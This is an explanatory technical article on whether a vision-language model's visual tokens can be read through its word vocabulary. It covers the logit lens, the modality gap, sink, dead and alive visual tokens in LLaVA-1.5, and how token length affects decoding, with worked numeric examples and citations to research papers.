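# Can a Language Model's Vocabulary Be Used to Read Its Visual Tokens?

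## What it means for a visual token to be in the vocabulary space

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many of these models contain an ordinary language model, the kind used in text chatbots, and pass the image to it as a series of vectors called visual tokens. The language model processes these vectors alongside the vectors for the user's words.

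To find out what a visual token carries, one can apply the matrix that the language model already uses to turn its internal vectors into scores for words, and read off the words with the highest scores. For example, the top word for a token from a patch of fur might be "cat". Whether this shows that the model represents the patch as the word "cat" depends on how the model's training works and on what exactly that claim means.

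In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist decoded the intermediate vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and named this way of reading them the logit lens. The decoded guesses converged fairly steadily on the model's final answer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Separately, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, trained an image encoder to feed a language model without changing the language model's weights. The combined system captioned pictures and answered questions about them. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, froze the image encoder too and trained only a linear map between the two networks. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), among others, later applied the logit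 lens to the visual tokens of models built this way, in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*.

### From an image to word scores

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), whose design is simple enough that we can follow a single image through the whole model. The version described here is LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

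Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, LLaVA crops it to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. An image encoder then turns each patch into a vector. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Inside the encoder, each patch can attend to every other patch, so the visual token for a patch of the cat's ear also carries information from elsewhere in the picture.

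A small trained network, the projector, converts these vectors to the language model's width, $d$. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$, so that $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the projector's. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead, which outputs 576 visual tokens with $d$ entries each.

The user's question takes another route. A tokenizer splits it into items from a fixed vocabulary $V$ of words and word pieces, and each item picks out its own row of the embedding matrix $W_E$, a table with $|V|$ rows of $d$ numbers. The model joins the two series end to end:

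$$X = [p_1, \dots, p_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_M]$$

Here the $p$ vectors are the visual tokens and the $e$ vectors are the embeddings of the $M$ text tokens. Each text embedding is a row of $W_E$, but visual tokens are not taken from $W_E$, so they can lie anywhere in the $d$-dimensional space. Merullo and colleagues call such inputs soft prompts, meaning vectors in the embedding space that do not correspond to discrete language tokens.

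From here on each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and $f$ comes from a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. So when the image comes before the question, the visual tokens' vectors don't depend on the question, and a single reading of them applies to every question about the image.

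After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary item. This gives one score, called a logit, for each item. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick its next word.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$. Llama models have separately learned matrices for the two, and LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, is derived from Llama. In these models, a vector can be close to the input row for "cat" without producing a high output score for "cat".

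### The logit lens formula

Belrose and colleagues derive the lens from the residual stream. Write $F_{\ell}$ for everything that a layer adds. The scores that the model finally outputs are then a function of the vector at any earlier layer plus whatever the later layers contribute:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\, W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

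$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The formula gives the scores that the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. It suits pre-norm transformers, which normalize the input of each sublayer but not the running vector itself.

Some write-ups leave out the normalization. For example, Neo and colleagues and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, give the lens as the hidden vector times the unembedding matrix. When reproducing a result, it helps to check the code, because the normalization rescales the vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the order of the words as well as their probabilities.

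The lens has a mixed record even on plain text. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues got poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, three later families of open language models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the top word was often just the input token. They also measured the lens's bias, meaning how far its average word probabilities over a body of text differ from those of the final layer. For a GPT-Neo model, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

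### No loss at the visual positions

When the lens works on text, it does so largely because of how the model was trained. A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position of its training text. Every position therefore contributes to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and reducing it pushes the final vector at each position toward the $W_U$ column of the next token.

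Adapter-based models, which join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a projector, usually have no counterpart to this for images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu and colleagues compute the loss only on the assistant's answers and the marker that ends them. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write out the version for captions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{caption}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{img}})$$

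The sum runs only over the caption's tokens $y_t$. One can also compute word scores at the visual positions, but training never compares them with a target.

In a second paper, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) trace how this affects the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each vector. At the final layer, the gradient for a visual token is exactly zero because no loss term contains its vector and no later layer attends to it. Replacing the final layer's output at all 576 visual positions with noise would not change the answer.

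In lower layers, the visual tokens do receive a training signal through attention. Text positions attend to them when predicting the caption, and the error flows back along the same connections in proportion to the attention weights. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that most patches receive very little of this signal, because most attention weights from text to image are small. Still, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained an entire image encoder from scratch using only this signal, though it was shared between just two vectors per image.

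Training of this kind makes a visual token useful for later positions to attend to, which is a different thing from making it score highly for "cat". A direct loss would look quite different. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add one in their earlier paper, and its gradient for a single patch with target word $v$ is

$$\sum_j p_j U_j - U_v$$

where $U_j$ is the unembedding vector of word $j$ and $p_j$ is the probability that the lens currently gives it. Following this gradient downhill moves the patch's vector toward the target word and away from whatever it decodes to now. Standard training has no such term.

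Liu and colleagues write that the first stage of LLaVA's training can align image features with the language model's word embeddings. In that stage they trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. But the loss measures only how probable the captions are, so the features can lie anywhere in the space that makes the captions probable, and aligning them with word embeddings is just one way to achieve this.

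What counts as a correct reading also differs between text and images. At a text position holding "Eiffel", a good reading at the last layer is the next word, "Tower", but at an image patch showing a cat, researchers want "cat", the content of the patch itself. Training on text gives no particular reason to expect a reading of the patch's own content. Neo and colleagues call it surprising that the lens works on visual tokens at all. They suggest that transformer layers may generally tend to build up vocabulary concepts, which would carry over to visual tokens because the same layers process every position.

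The argument about the missing loss does not apply in the same form to early-fusion models, which train on images and text together from the start. In the "unified token space" design examined in *VIVAS* (2026), the vocabulary includes visual entries, and the model predicts the next token at image positions too. The target at those positions is a visual code, not a word. Chameleon and Emu3 are well-known examples. Papers differ in how they use the labels. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) reserve "early fusion" for models that bypass separate encoders, whereas Meta applied the phrase to Llama 4, which has an image encoder. An and colleagues also class Qwen2.5-VL as "mid-fusion" and native, while Neo and colleagues treat its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, as adapter-style. It is safer to check whether a model has an image encoder and which positions enter its loss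 than to rely on the label.

### Four claims in one phrase

To say that a visual token "lives in the vocabulary space" can mean any of the following:

1. The token lies near a word's input embedding. The embedding lens tests this by listing the rows of $W_E$ with the highest cosine similarity to the token, that is, the rows that point most nearly the same way.
2. The token decodes to a fitting word through the unembedding matrix, which is what the logit lens tests.
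3. The token resembles the internal vectors that the language model produces for words in context. LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, searches a stored collection of such vectors.
4. The model uses the token as it would use that word.

Even an ordinary text token passes different tests of being in the vocabulary space at different layers. Consider "cat" in "The cat sat". At the input, its vector is exactly the "cat" row of the embedding matrix $W_E$. By the last layer, the vector should decode to a likely next word, perhaps "sat", and "cat" may rank far below it. In between, the vector should resemble those of "cat" in similar sentences more than any row of the embedding or unembedding matrix. So a visual token that fails one test at one layer is not necessarily foreign to the language model.

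Merullo and colleagues show that a language model can make good use of vectors that are not words. Their version with a CLIP image encoder kept both the encoder and the language model frozen and connected them with a linear map. It scored 54.9 on CIDEr-D, a measure of agreement with human captions, on a standard set of photographs. A comparison model that also tuned the image encoder and added trained layers to the language model scored 47.5. These scores don't establish where the vectors lie, because the linear map could place them wherever they produced the best captions.

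Some encoders transferred more word-like information than others. For pictures of animals, the captions named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, which was trained on captions, 43% with an encoder trained on category labels, and 13% with BEIT, which was trained on images alone. When the BEIT captions named the wrong animal, they tended to name a closely related one. In that system, a picture of a squirrel seems to have worked more like a loose description of something small and furry than like the word "squirrel", and the vocabulary may have no single entry for that description.

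The claim that a model uses the information in its visual tokens has to be tested with an intervention. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens covering an object with an average vector and checked whether the model still named the object. In another experiment, they blocked attention from those tokens to the position where the answer begins. Such experiments can show that the model uses the information in these tokens. Showing that a token functions as the word "cat" would require a stricter test, such as replacing it with the embedding of "cat" and finding that the model behaves the same way. Krojer and colleagues list as a limitation that they have not studied whether the descriptions LatentLens returns relate to the model's behaviour.

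### A lens always returns a word

Krojer and colleagues point out that the embedding lens and the logit lens are the same procedure with different components. Both score every vocabulary item against the vector, sort the scores and return the top few items, even if none of them matches the vector well.

An example with a three-word vocabulary illustrates the consequence. The model has three dimensions, and the table gives the unembedding vectors. The vector to decode is $h = (0.2,\ 0.1,\ 10)$, which lies almost entirely along the third dimension, where no word has any component. The normalization is the kind found in Llama models, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries (about 5.8 here), with the learned weights set to one.

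| Word | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | 0.035 | 34.5% |
| car | (0, 1, 0) | 0.017 | 33.9% |
| sky | (−1, −1, 0) | −0.052 | 31.6% |

The lens returns "cat" as the top word. Printing only that word hides the fact that the probabilities are close to a three-way tie, and that the cosine similarity between $h$ and "cat" is 0.02, which means the two are almost at right angles.

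Probabilities don't reliably protect against this either. If we make the vector a hundred times longer, $(20,\ 10,\ 1000)$, and leave out the normalization, the scores become 20, 10 and −30, and "cat" has a probability above 99.99%, even though the vector's direction has not changed.

In a real model, tens of thousands of word vectors spread over thousands of dimensions, and probably every direction overlaps with some of them. Every vector, even one of random numbers, has a top-ranked word. Some of these words will fit the picture by chance, and more will if we count any of the top five. A useful test is therefore how much more often the returned words fit their own patch than a patch from another image.

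## Measuring how far visual tokens lie from text tokens

Every lens compares a visual token with vectors that come from text. If image vectors and text vectors lie in different regions of the space, the comparison might fail. Researchers first measured such a separation in CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder, and called it the modality gap.

### The gap in CLIP

CLIP turns a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another, and scales both to length one. Its contrastive training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs, so a photograph and its caption should end up close together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found instead that images and captions occupy completely separate regions. They measured the gap as the distance between the two centroids, or average vectors:

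$$\text{gap} = \Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i \Big\|$$

Here $x_i$ is an image vector and $y_i$ is the vector of its caption. For 5,000 pairs the distance was 0.82, on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to a "cone effect", in which a deep network tends to send all its inputs in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between embeddings of different images was 0.56 in a trained image network and 0.99 in an untrained one. Each random initialization produces a different cone, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start out apart, and training keeps them apart. When the researchers rotated the text vectors so that the gap began near zero (0.04), training widened it to 0.75. Without the rotation, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

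Later work attributes more of the gap to training. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also finds that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, and that only a few of the vectors' dimensions account for it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even in an idealized simulation without the other suggested causes, and attributes it to the contrastive loss.

The size of the gap is a poor guide to how well CLIP works. Liang and colleagues shifted the vectors and raised accuracy on one set of everyday images from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger gap, and on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller one. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that two studies found that narrowing the gap after training can make performance worse. CLIP classifies an image by ranking several captions against it, and an offset that all the captions share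 adds about the same amount to every score, so it has little effect on the ranking.

### Inside a language model, the text moves too

CLIP's gap is between two fixed sets of outputs, but a language model has no single set of text vectors to compare with visual tokens. One could use the rows of the embedding matrix, or the vectors of caption words at any layer. Krojer and colleagues tracked how far tokens drift from their own input vectors in models with a frozen language model. Text tokens' cosine similarity to their input often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while that of visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. So if the gap changes between two layers of such a model, most of the movement may have been in the text tokens. But in Qwen2-VL, whose training also changed the language model, the visual tokens' similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

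There are several ways to measure the separation, and each can miss something.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | Average the visual tokens, average the text tokens, and take the distance | Groups within each set. Visual tokens are also usually longer, which inflates the distance |
| Median cosine similarity | Compare every visual token with every text token and take the middle value | A close match to a few words |
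| Composition of clusters | Group similar vectors and count how many in each group come from images | Small mixed regions, if image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens in the sample |
| Local neighbourhoods | Look for a token's nearest text vectors, or its position within a small region | The overall distance between the two sets |

A visual token's median similarity to the vocabulary is particularly easy to misread. For us to read a token as a cat, it only needs to be near "cat" and perhaps a few related words, out of tens of thousands. Its median similarity could be close to zero even if the token were perfectly readable.

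In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, an early study of the gap inside language models, Shukor and Cord (2024) connected image, video and audio encoders to frozen language models. For each example, they measured the cosine similarity between the average perceptual token and the average text token. Each modality occupied its own narrow cone, and the similarity between perceptual and text tokens was only about 0.1 in models trained on single tasks and 0.15 in a variant of LLaVA-1.5. The similarity was much higher, at 0.45 and 0.58 respectively, for the outputs of the attention sublayers, which are added to the tokens' running vectors.

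Shukor and Cord also found that models with a higher similarity score tended to do better on benchmarks and hallucinate less. Some of these comparisons used earlier and later checkpoints of the same model. A model improves in many ways at once during training, so the correlation doesn't show that closeness to text causes the better results.

Visual tokens can be readable even when their average similarity to text tokens is low. In the earlier three-word example, the vector $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 10)$ decoded to "cat" by a narrow margin. Suppose every cat patch gives this vector and every car patch gives $(0.1,\ 0.2,\ 10)$. The two vectors are almost identical, and both are almost at right angles to the vectors for "cat" and "car". Yet "cat" ranks above "car" on every cat patch and below it on every car patch. A single reading is still weak evidence, but the fact that the order changes with the content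 of the patch is evidence that the tokens are readable.

More generally, we can split a visual token into an offset $c$ that all visual tokens share and a part $s$ that belongs to the patch. Leaving out the normalization, the logit lens score for a word with unembedding vector $U_w$ is then

$$h \cdot U_w = c \cdot U_w + s \cdot U_w$$

The size of the gap depends mainly on $c$. If $c$ is nearly at right angles to the word vectors, it hardly affects the ranking, however long it is, but if it overlaps with some of them, it raises the same words in the ranking for every patch. The lens relies on $s$ to distinguish a cat from a car, and averaging over an image cancels much of $s$.

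### Sink, dead and alive tokens

The discussion so far has treated visual tokens as one population. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector produced from 10,000 photographs and found three groups.

Dead tokens make up about 30% of visual tokens. To find them, the researchers grouped the tokens of each image that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to a chosen token. The largest cluster was nearly the same for every image, and its centres in different images had a similarity above 0.98. These tokens lie far from the word embeddings, and the embedding lens returns punctuation and word fragments for them. They also receive little attention from the text.

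Sink tokens are named after attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. Fan and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Some originate in the image encoder and are identified by a vector longer than 75 in CLIP's last layer. Others develop inside the language model. In models built on Llama-2-7B, a token qualifies as this second kind if coordinate 1415 or 2533 of its vector is at least 20 times the vector's root mean square. Both kinds are almost identical from one image to the next, even before the language model's first layer.

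The remaining tokens, roughly 60% of the total, are alive tokens. They vary with the image and, according to Fan and colleagues, lie near the centre of the text embeddings.

To check that the groups differ in function, the researchers removed tokens before the language model's first layer and measured the effect on benchmarks:

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting hallucination | Average |
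|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The comparison with random removal is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 can do without its dead tokens. The one-point gain in the average is a narrower result, because nearly all of it comes from locating objects and the other three scores barely changed.

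The grouping also doesn't appear in every model. LLaVA-1.5-13B shows almost the same clusters, but Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, and suggest that newer image encoders produce less redundant tokens. The 60% figure therefore applies to LLaVA-1.5 and perhaps to closely related models.

### Does the sorting hold up?

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, repeated the analysis on LLaVA-1.5-7B and largely confirmed the groups. They compared each group's centre across images and found a similarity above 0.99 for the dead tokens and both kinds of sink, and 0.86 for the alive tokens. So even the alive tokens share a large component across images.

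Fan and colleagues use a shortcut to label individual tokens. They assign each cluster the word piece nearest to its centre, such as "jav" for the sinks that develop in the language model, and then look for tokens whose own nearest word piece is the same. But many members of a cluster are nearest to some other word piece, and Kim and colleagues found that the shortcut mislabels a substantial share of these sink tokens as alive. Fan and colleagues used it to choose which sink tokens to remove, so their result for sinks may cover only some of them.

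Comparing each token directly with the centres of the groups works better if the alive group also has a centre. Without one, the method labelled alive tokens as dead, because they were closer to the dead centre than to any word embedding. This qualifies the claim that alive tokens cluster around the text. They may be closer to it than dead tokens are, but they still form their own cluster, and the modality gap remains even without the other 40% of tokens.

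Kim and colleagues also question whether dead tokens are always useless. They took three existing methods that speed up a model by discarding visual tokens, set each to discard half, and exempted one group of tokens at a time. Exempting alive tokens raised average performance on ten benchmarks by 1.1% to 1.3%. Exempting dead tokens made almost no difference with two of the methods but raised performance by 0.93% with the third, DivPrune, which keeps the most varied set of tokens it can find.

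This gain is hard to interpret. The number of discarded tokens was fixed, so sparing dead tokens meant discarding others, including more sink tokens in the case of DivPrune. None of the ten benchmarks is devoted to locating objects, the kind of task where Fan and colleagues saw their improvement. The two sets of results are compatible, because dead tokens may not help a model that keeps all its alive tokens, but the mix of remaining tokens may affect performance once half have been removed.

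Other models also show signs of separate populations. At layer 16, Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each visual token and its nearest neighbour in their stored collection of words in context. When they connected CLIP to Llama 3 or Qwen2, the distribution had two peaks, one at about 0.15 to 0.2 and one at about 0.35 to 0.4. If the tokens were split evenly between the peaks, the average would be around 0.28, though few tokens are near that value. Models with the SigLIP image encoder mostly had one peak.

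Krojer and colleagues suggest that the higher peak could be tokens for prominent content and the lower peak tokens for the background. The lower peak may instead contain dead tokens, since LLaVA-1.5 uses the same CLIP encoder. Sorting the same tokens by both methods would show which explanation is right.

### Where images and text mix

Even if most visual tokens lie far from text, there may be small regions where the two meet. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, searched for such regions by dividing the vectors at a given layer into 8,192 neighbourhoods. Their model describes each vector as

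$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of neighbourhood $k$, the ten columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which its members vary, $z$ gives the position along those directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise. They call a neighbourhood mixed if neither images nor text supply at least 80% of its members.

Kachko and colleagues drew equal numbers of image and text tokens from each image-caption pair, because an image typically yields about ten times as many tokens as its caption. If they had used every token, a region containing the same share of the image tokens as of the text tokens would have been about 91% visual and would not have counted as mixed.

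In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the number of mixed neighbourhoods rose with depth, from 0 at layer 8 to 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 464 at layer 9 to 61 at layer 18, then rose to 128 at layer 27. The researchers connect this second pattern to the model's design, which feeds visual features into several early layers of the language model as well as its input. That explanation fits, but they examined only three layers of each model and did not test a version without the extra inputs. Mixed neighbourhoods never exceeded 6% of the total in either model. The ones they show make sense. One from Qwen3-VL contains patches of polar bears together with the words "polar bear" from captions.

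A global comparison of raw vectors can miss information that the vectors contain, as a retrieval test by Kachko and colleagues shows. For each of 1,000 object categories, they took a photograph, a picture of the category's written name, and the name as ordinary text. They then matched these by cosine similarity, where guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. In several tests at the middle layers, the raw vectors gave the right match only 0.4% to 0.7% of the time. When the researchers instead described each vector by its neighbourhoods and its position within them, the rate was above 27%. The difference was smaller at layer 29 of LLaVA, where the success rate for matching photographs to text rose from 27.1% to 34.7%.

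The researchers also moved the models' vectors part of the way toward a neighbourhood's centre during processing and checked whether the output turned to the corresponding concept. At layer 8 of LLaVA, where they had found no mixed neighbourhoods, moving visual tokens toward centres made up mostly of text scored 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance and fluency. This was almost as high as the 1.31 for centres made up mostly of image tokens. Both scores are medians of each concept's best result over 15 intervention strengths, so they show what is possible with tuning. Still, the model could evidently use a text-like vector at an image position even where the two modalities lay apart.

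### Report results by token group

Suppose a lens returns a fitting word for 30% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens. If all of these successes are on alive tokens, which make up 60% of the total, the success rate is 50% among alive tokens and zero among the rest. This difference matters when comparing lenses or layers, because even a better decoder can't recover a patch's content from a token that is nearly the same for every image. It is therefore best to report decodability separately for each group, along with the group's size.

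The sorting should not rely on the same word similarities that the lens measures. Otherwise, tokens with sensible nearest words are more likely to count as alive, and the alive group will look readable partly because of how it was selected. Sorting by similarity across images avoids this problem, as do the tests for sinks. For a model such as Qwen3-VL, one should first check whether a repetitive cluster exists.

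Dead tokens are also useful as a control. The lens returns words for them too, but these words hardly depend on the picture, so any that a judge marks as fitting probably match by chance. If the judge marks a clearly higher share of words as fitting for alive tokens, some of those tokens are readable, even when the centroids are far apart and the average cosine similarity is near zero.

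## Checking the size of visual tokens

Visual tokens are usually much longer than word embeddings. Length here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries. In LLaVA-1.5, the average visual token is about 37 times as long as the average word embedding. This difference doesn't directly affect which words the logit lens returns, but it affects how much each layer can change a visual token's direction. Researchers disagree about whether that harms the model.

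### How pre-norm lets vectors grow

Most current language models are pre-norm transformers. Each of their sublayers, whether attention or feed-forward, makes a normalized copy of the running vector $h$, computes an update from that copy, and adds the update to the original $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad \text{Norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

This is the same normalization as in the three-word example. Here $d$ is the number of entries, $g$ contains the learned weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

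Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the sublayer returns the update $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$, which has length 1 and is at right angles to $h$. The new vector is $(2.2,\ 4.6)$, with length 5.1. If the starting vector is ten times longer, $(30, 40)$, its normalized copy is the same, so the sublayer returns the same update. The new vector is then $(29.2,\ 40.6)$, with length 50.01. The update turns the short vector by 11.3 degrees but the long one by only 1.1 degrees.

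Both vectors also grew slightly. When an update is at right angles to the running vector, their squared lengths add, so the vector gets longer with every sublayer. Only an update that points partly backwards can shorten it. The original transformer design, known as post-norm, normalizes the sum instead, which limits its length. But the training signal must then pass through a normalization at every step, which makes deep networks harder to train.

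Image encoders are usually pre-norm transformers too, and Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) attribute the length of visual tokens to this in *The Unseen Bias*. An image has already been through a deep network when it reaches the language model, while a word embedding comes straight from a table. CLIP's outputs had an average length of 29, and those of three other encoders averaged between 59 and 72. Word embeddings averaged 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B, 1.09 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.38 in Qwen3-8B.

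### Lengths after the projector

The projector could remove this difference, since it can output vectors of any length. Li and colleagues measured visual tokens on both sides of the projector in four models, using 1,000 samples from three benchmarks:

| Model | Before projector | After projector | Word embeddings | Ratio after projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
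| Qwen2.5-VL | 3484.24 | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.93 | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

LLaVA-1.5's projector lengthens the vectors, while the other three projectors shorten them. Those three all contain a normalization layer, yet their output lengths differ by a factor of about 12. A normalization layer in the projector therefore doesn't guarantee short visual tokens, because its learned weights and any later layers can lengthen the vectors again.

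Token lengths also vary widely around these averages. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation after the projector is 45.58, which is larger than the mean. Since lengths can't be negative, this implies that a minority of very long tokens pulls up the average. This is consistent with an earlier measurement by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Semantics*. On 5,000 image-caption pairs, LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens ranged from about 10 to 1,000 in length, and its text tokens from about 0.3 to 1. The median would describe a typical token better than the mean, and separate figures for sink tokens and the rest would be better still.

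The difference can be larger in other combinations of encoder and language model. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained with frozen language models, visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. The longest visual tokens had lengths above 100,000 in some models built on Llama 3 and Qwen2, but were only around 1,000 in those built on OLMo.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the word embeddings adapt to long visual tokens. In Qwen2-VL, the markers that open and close an image have the longest embeddings, with lengths of 2.46 and 2.33, while no embedding in the original language model was longer than 1.03. They read this as compensation for the mismatch. The evidence is weak, though. The average embedding length grew from 0.80 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-VL but fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68, in Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2.5-VL, the longer of the two markers is still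 only about 1/26 as long as an average visual token.

### Why a long token turns slowly

The earlier example, in which the same update turned a short vector further than a long one, follows from a general formula that Li and colleagues derive. Take an update of length $C$ at an angle $\phi$ to the running vector $h$, and split it into two parts. The part along $h$ has length $C\cos\phi$ and only makes the vector longer or shorter. The part at right angles to $h$ has length $C\sin\phi$ and turns it. After the addition, the new vector extends $\|h\| + C\cos\phi$ in the old direction and $C\sin\phi$ across it. The ratio of the two is the tangent of the turning angle $\theta$:

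$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\|h\| + C\cos\phi}$$

The formula follows from geometry alone, but using it to compare images with text requires two assumptions. The first is that, in a given layer, visual and text tokens receive updates of the same length $C$. The second is that these updates make the same expected angle $\phi$ with the running vector. Pre-norm partly supports the first assumption, because the length of the incoming vector can't affect the update. However, the vector's direction can affect it, and visual tokens point in different directions from text tokens.

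For example, let $C = 1$ and $\phi = 90°$, so that $\tan\theta = 1/\|h\|$. In LLaVA-1.5, an average visual token of length 39.96 turns by 1.4 degrees, and a text token of length 1.08 turns by 43 degrees. In Kimi-VL, a visual token of length 4.78 turns by 12 degrees, and a text token of length 0.85 turns by 50 degrees.

We can extend the illustration over several layers by making every update have a length of 1 and be at right angles to everything before it. After eight updates, or four layers, the text token's cosine similarity to its own input is 0.36. The LLaVA visual token's similarity is still 0.99 after 32 updates. Krojer and colleagues found roughly this pattern with frozen language models, where text tokens quickly lost their resemblance to their input and visual tokens mostly kept it. As the text token grows, each update turns it less. The ninth turns it by only 18 degrees, so the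 difference in turning speed is greatest in the first few layers.

To test the prediction in real models, Li and colleagues compared each token's vector with its vector one layer earlier. Visual tokens changed more slowly than text tokens in all four models. The difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, whose visual token vectors are very long, than in Kimi-VL and the GLM model. This ordering matches the formula's prediction, though four models are a small sample and they differ in many other ways.

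A fifth model, Ovis 2.5, is an exception. It builds its visual tokens from a table of visual vocabulary entries, which is like the embedding table for words. The visual tokens have an average length of 64.00, compared with 1.38 for its word embeddings, yet its visual and text tokens changed at almost the same rate. If the updates were all at right angles, those to visual tokens would have to be 46 times as long as those to text tokens.

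Li and colleagues suggest that building tokens from a vocabulary may itself prevent the slow turning. But the formula depends only on the vector's length and the update's length and angle, so how a token enters the model can matter only by affecting these. At least one of the assumptions may fail in Ovis, or its visual tokens may be shorter than the table entries. Ovis mixes several entries into each visual token, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than their average length. Measuring the mixed tokens would show whether they are shorter than the table entries.

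The assumption of equal updates may also fail when training changes the language model, because its layers can then produce larger updates for visual tokens. This might be why the visual tokens in Qwen2-VL moved so far from their input. Measuring directly how far visual tokens turn between layers is therefore better than inferring it from their lengths at the input.

### Length cancels out in the logit lens

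Since visual tokens are so long, one might expect their length to distort the words that the logit lens returns. The final normalization prevents this. If we multiply $h$ by any positive number $\alpha$, the numerator and the denominator of the normalization both grow by the same factor (ignoring $\epsilon$, which is negligible at these lengths):

$$\text{Norm}(\alpha h) = \frac{\alpha h}{\alpha\,\|h\|/\sqrt{d}} \odot g = \text{Norm}(h)$$

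The logit lens multiplies this normalized vector by $W_U$, so the original vector's length affects neither the ranking of the words nor their probabilities. In the three-word example with normalization, "cat" keeps its probability of 34.5% however long we make the vector. Even without normalization, the ranking stays the same, because changing the vector's length multiplies every score by the same positive number. The embedding lens and LatentLens use cosine similarity, which also doesn't depend on length.

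This argument applies to a vector whose extra length is spread across its entries. If a vector is long because a few entries are huge, those entries dominate the root mean square, and normalization shrinks the others to almost nothing, which affects the reading. Krojer and colleagues checked for this by plotting the entries of the longest visual token from each of their nine models. In every case the entries followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the extra length was spread over all 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. Typical entries were between 10 and 20 in the OLMo models and between 1,700 and 11,000 in the others. They plotted only one token per model, so others are still worth checking, especially the sink tokens that develop inside the language model, which researchers identify by their few very large entries.

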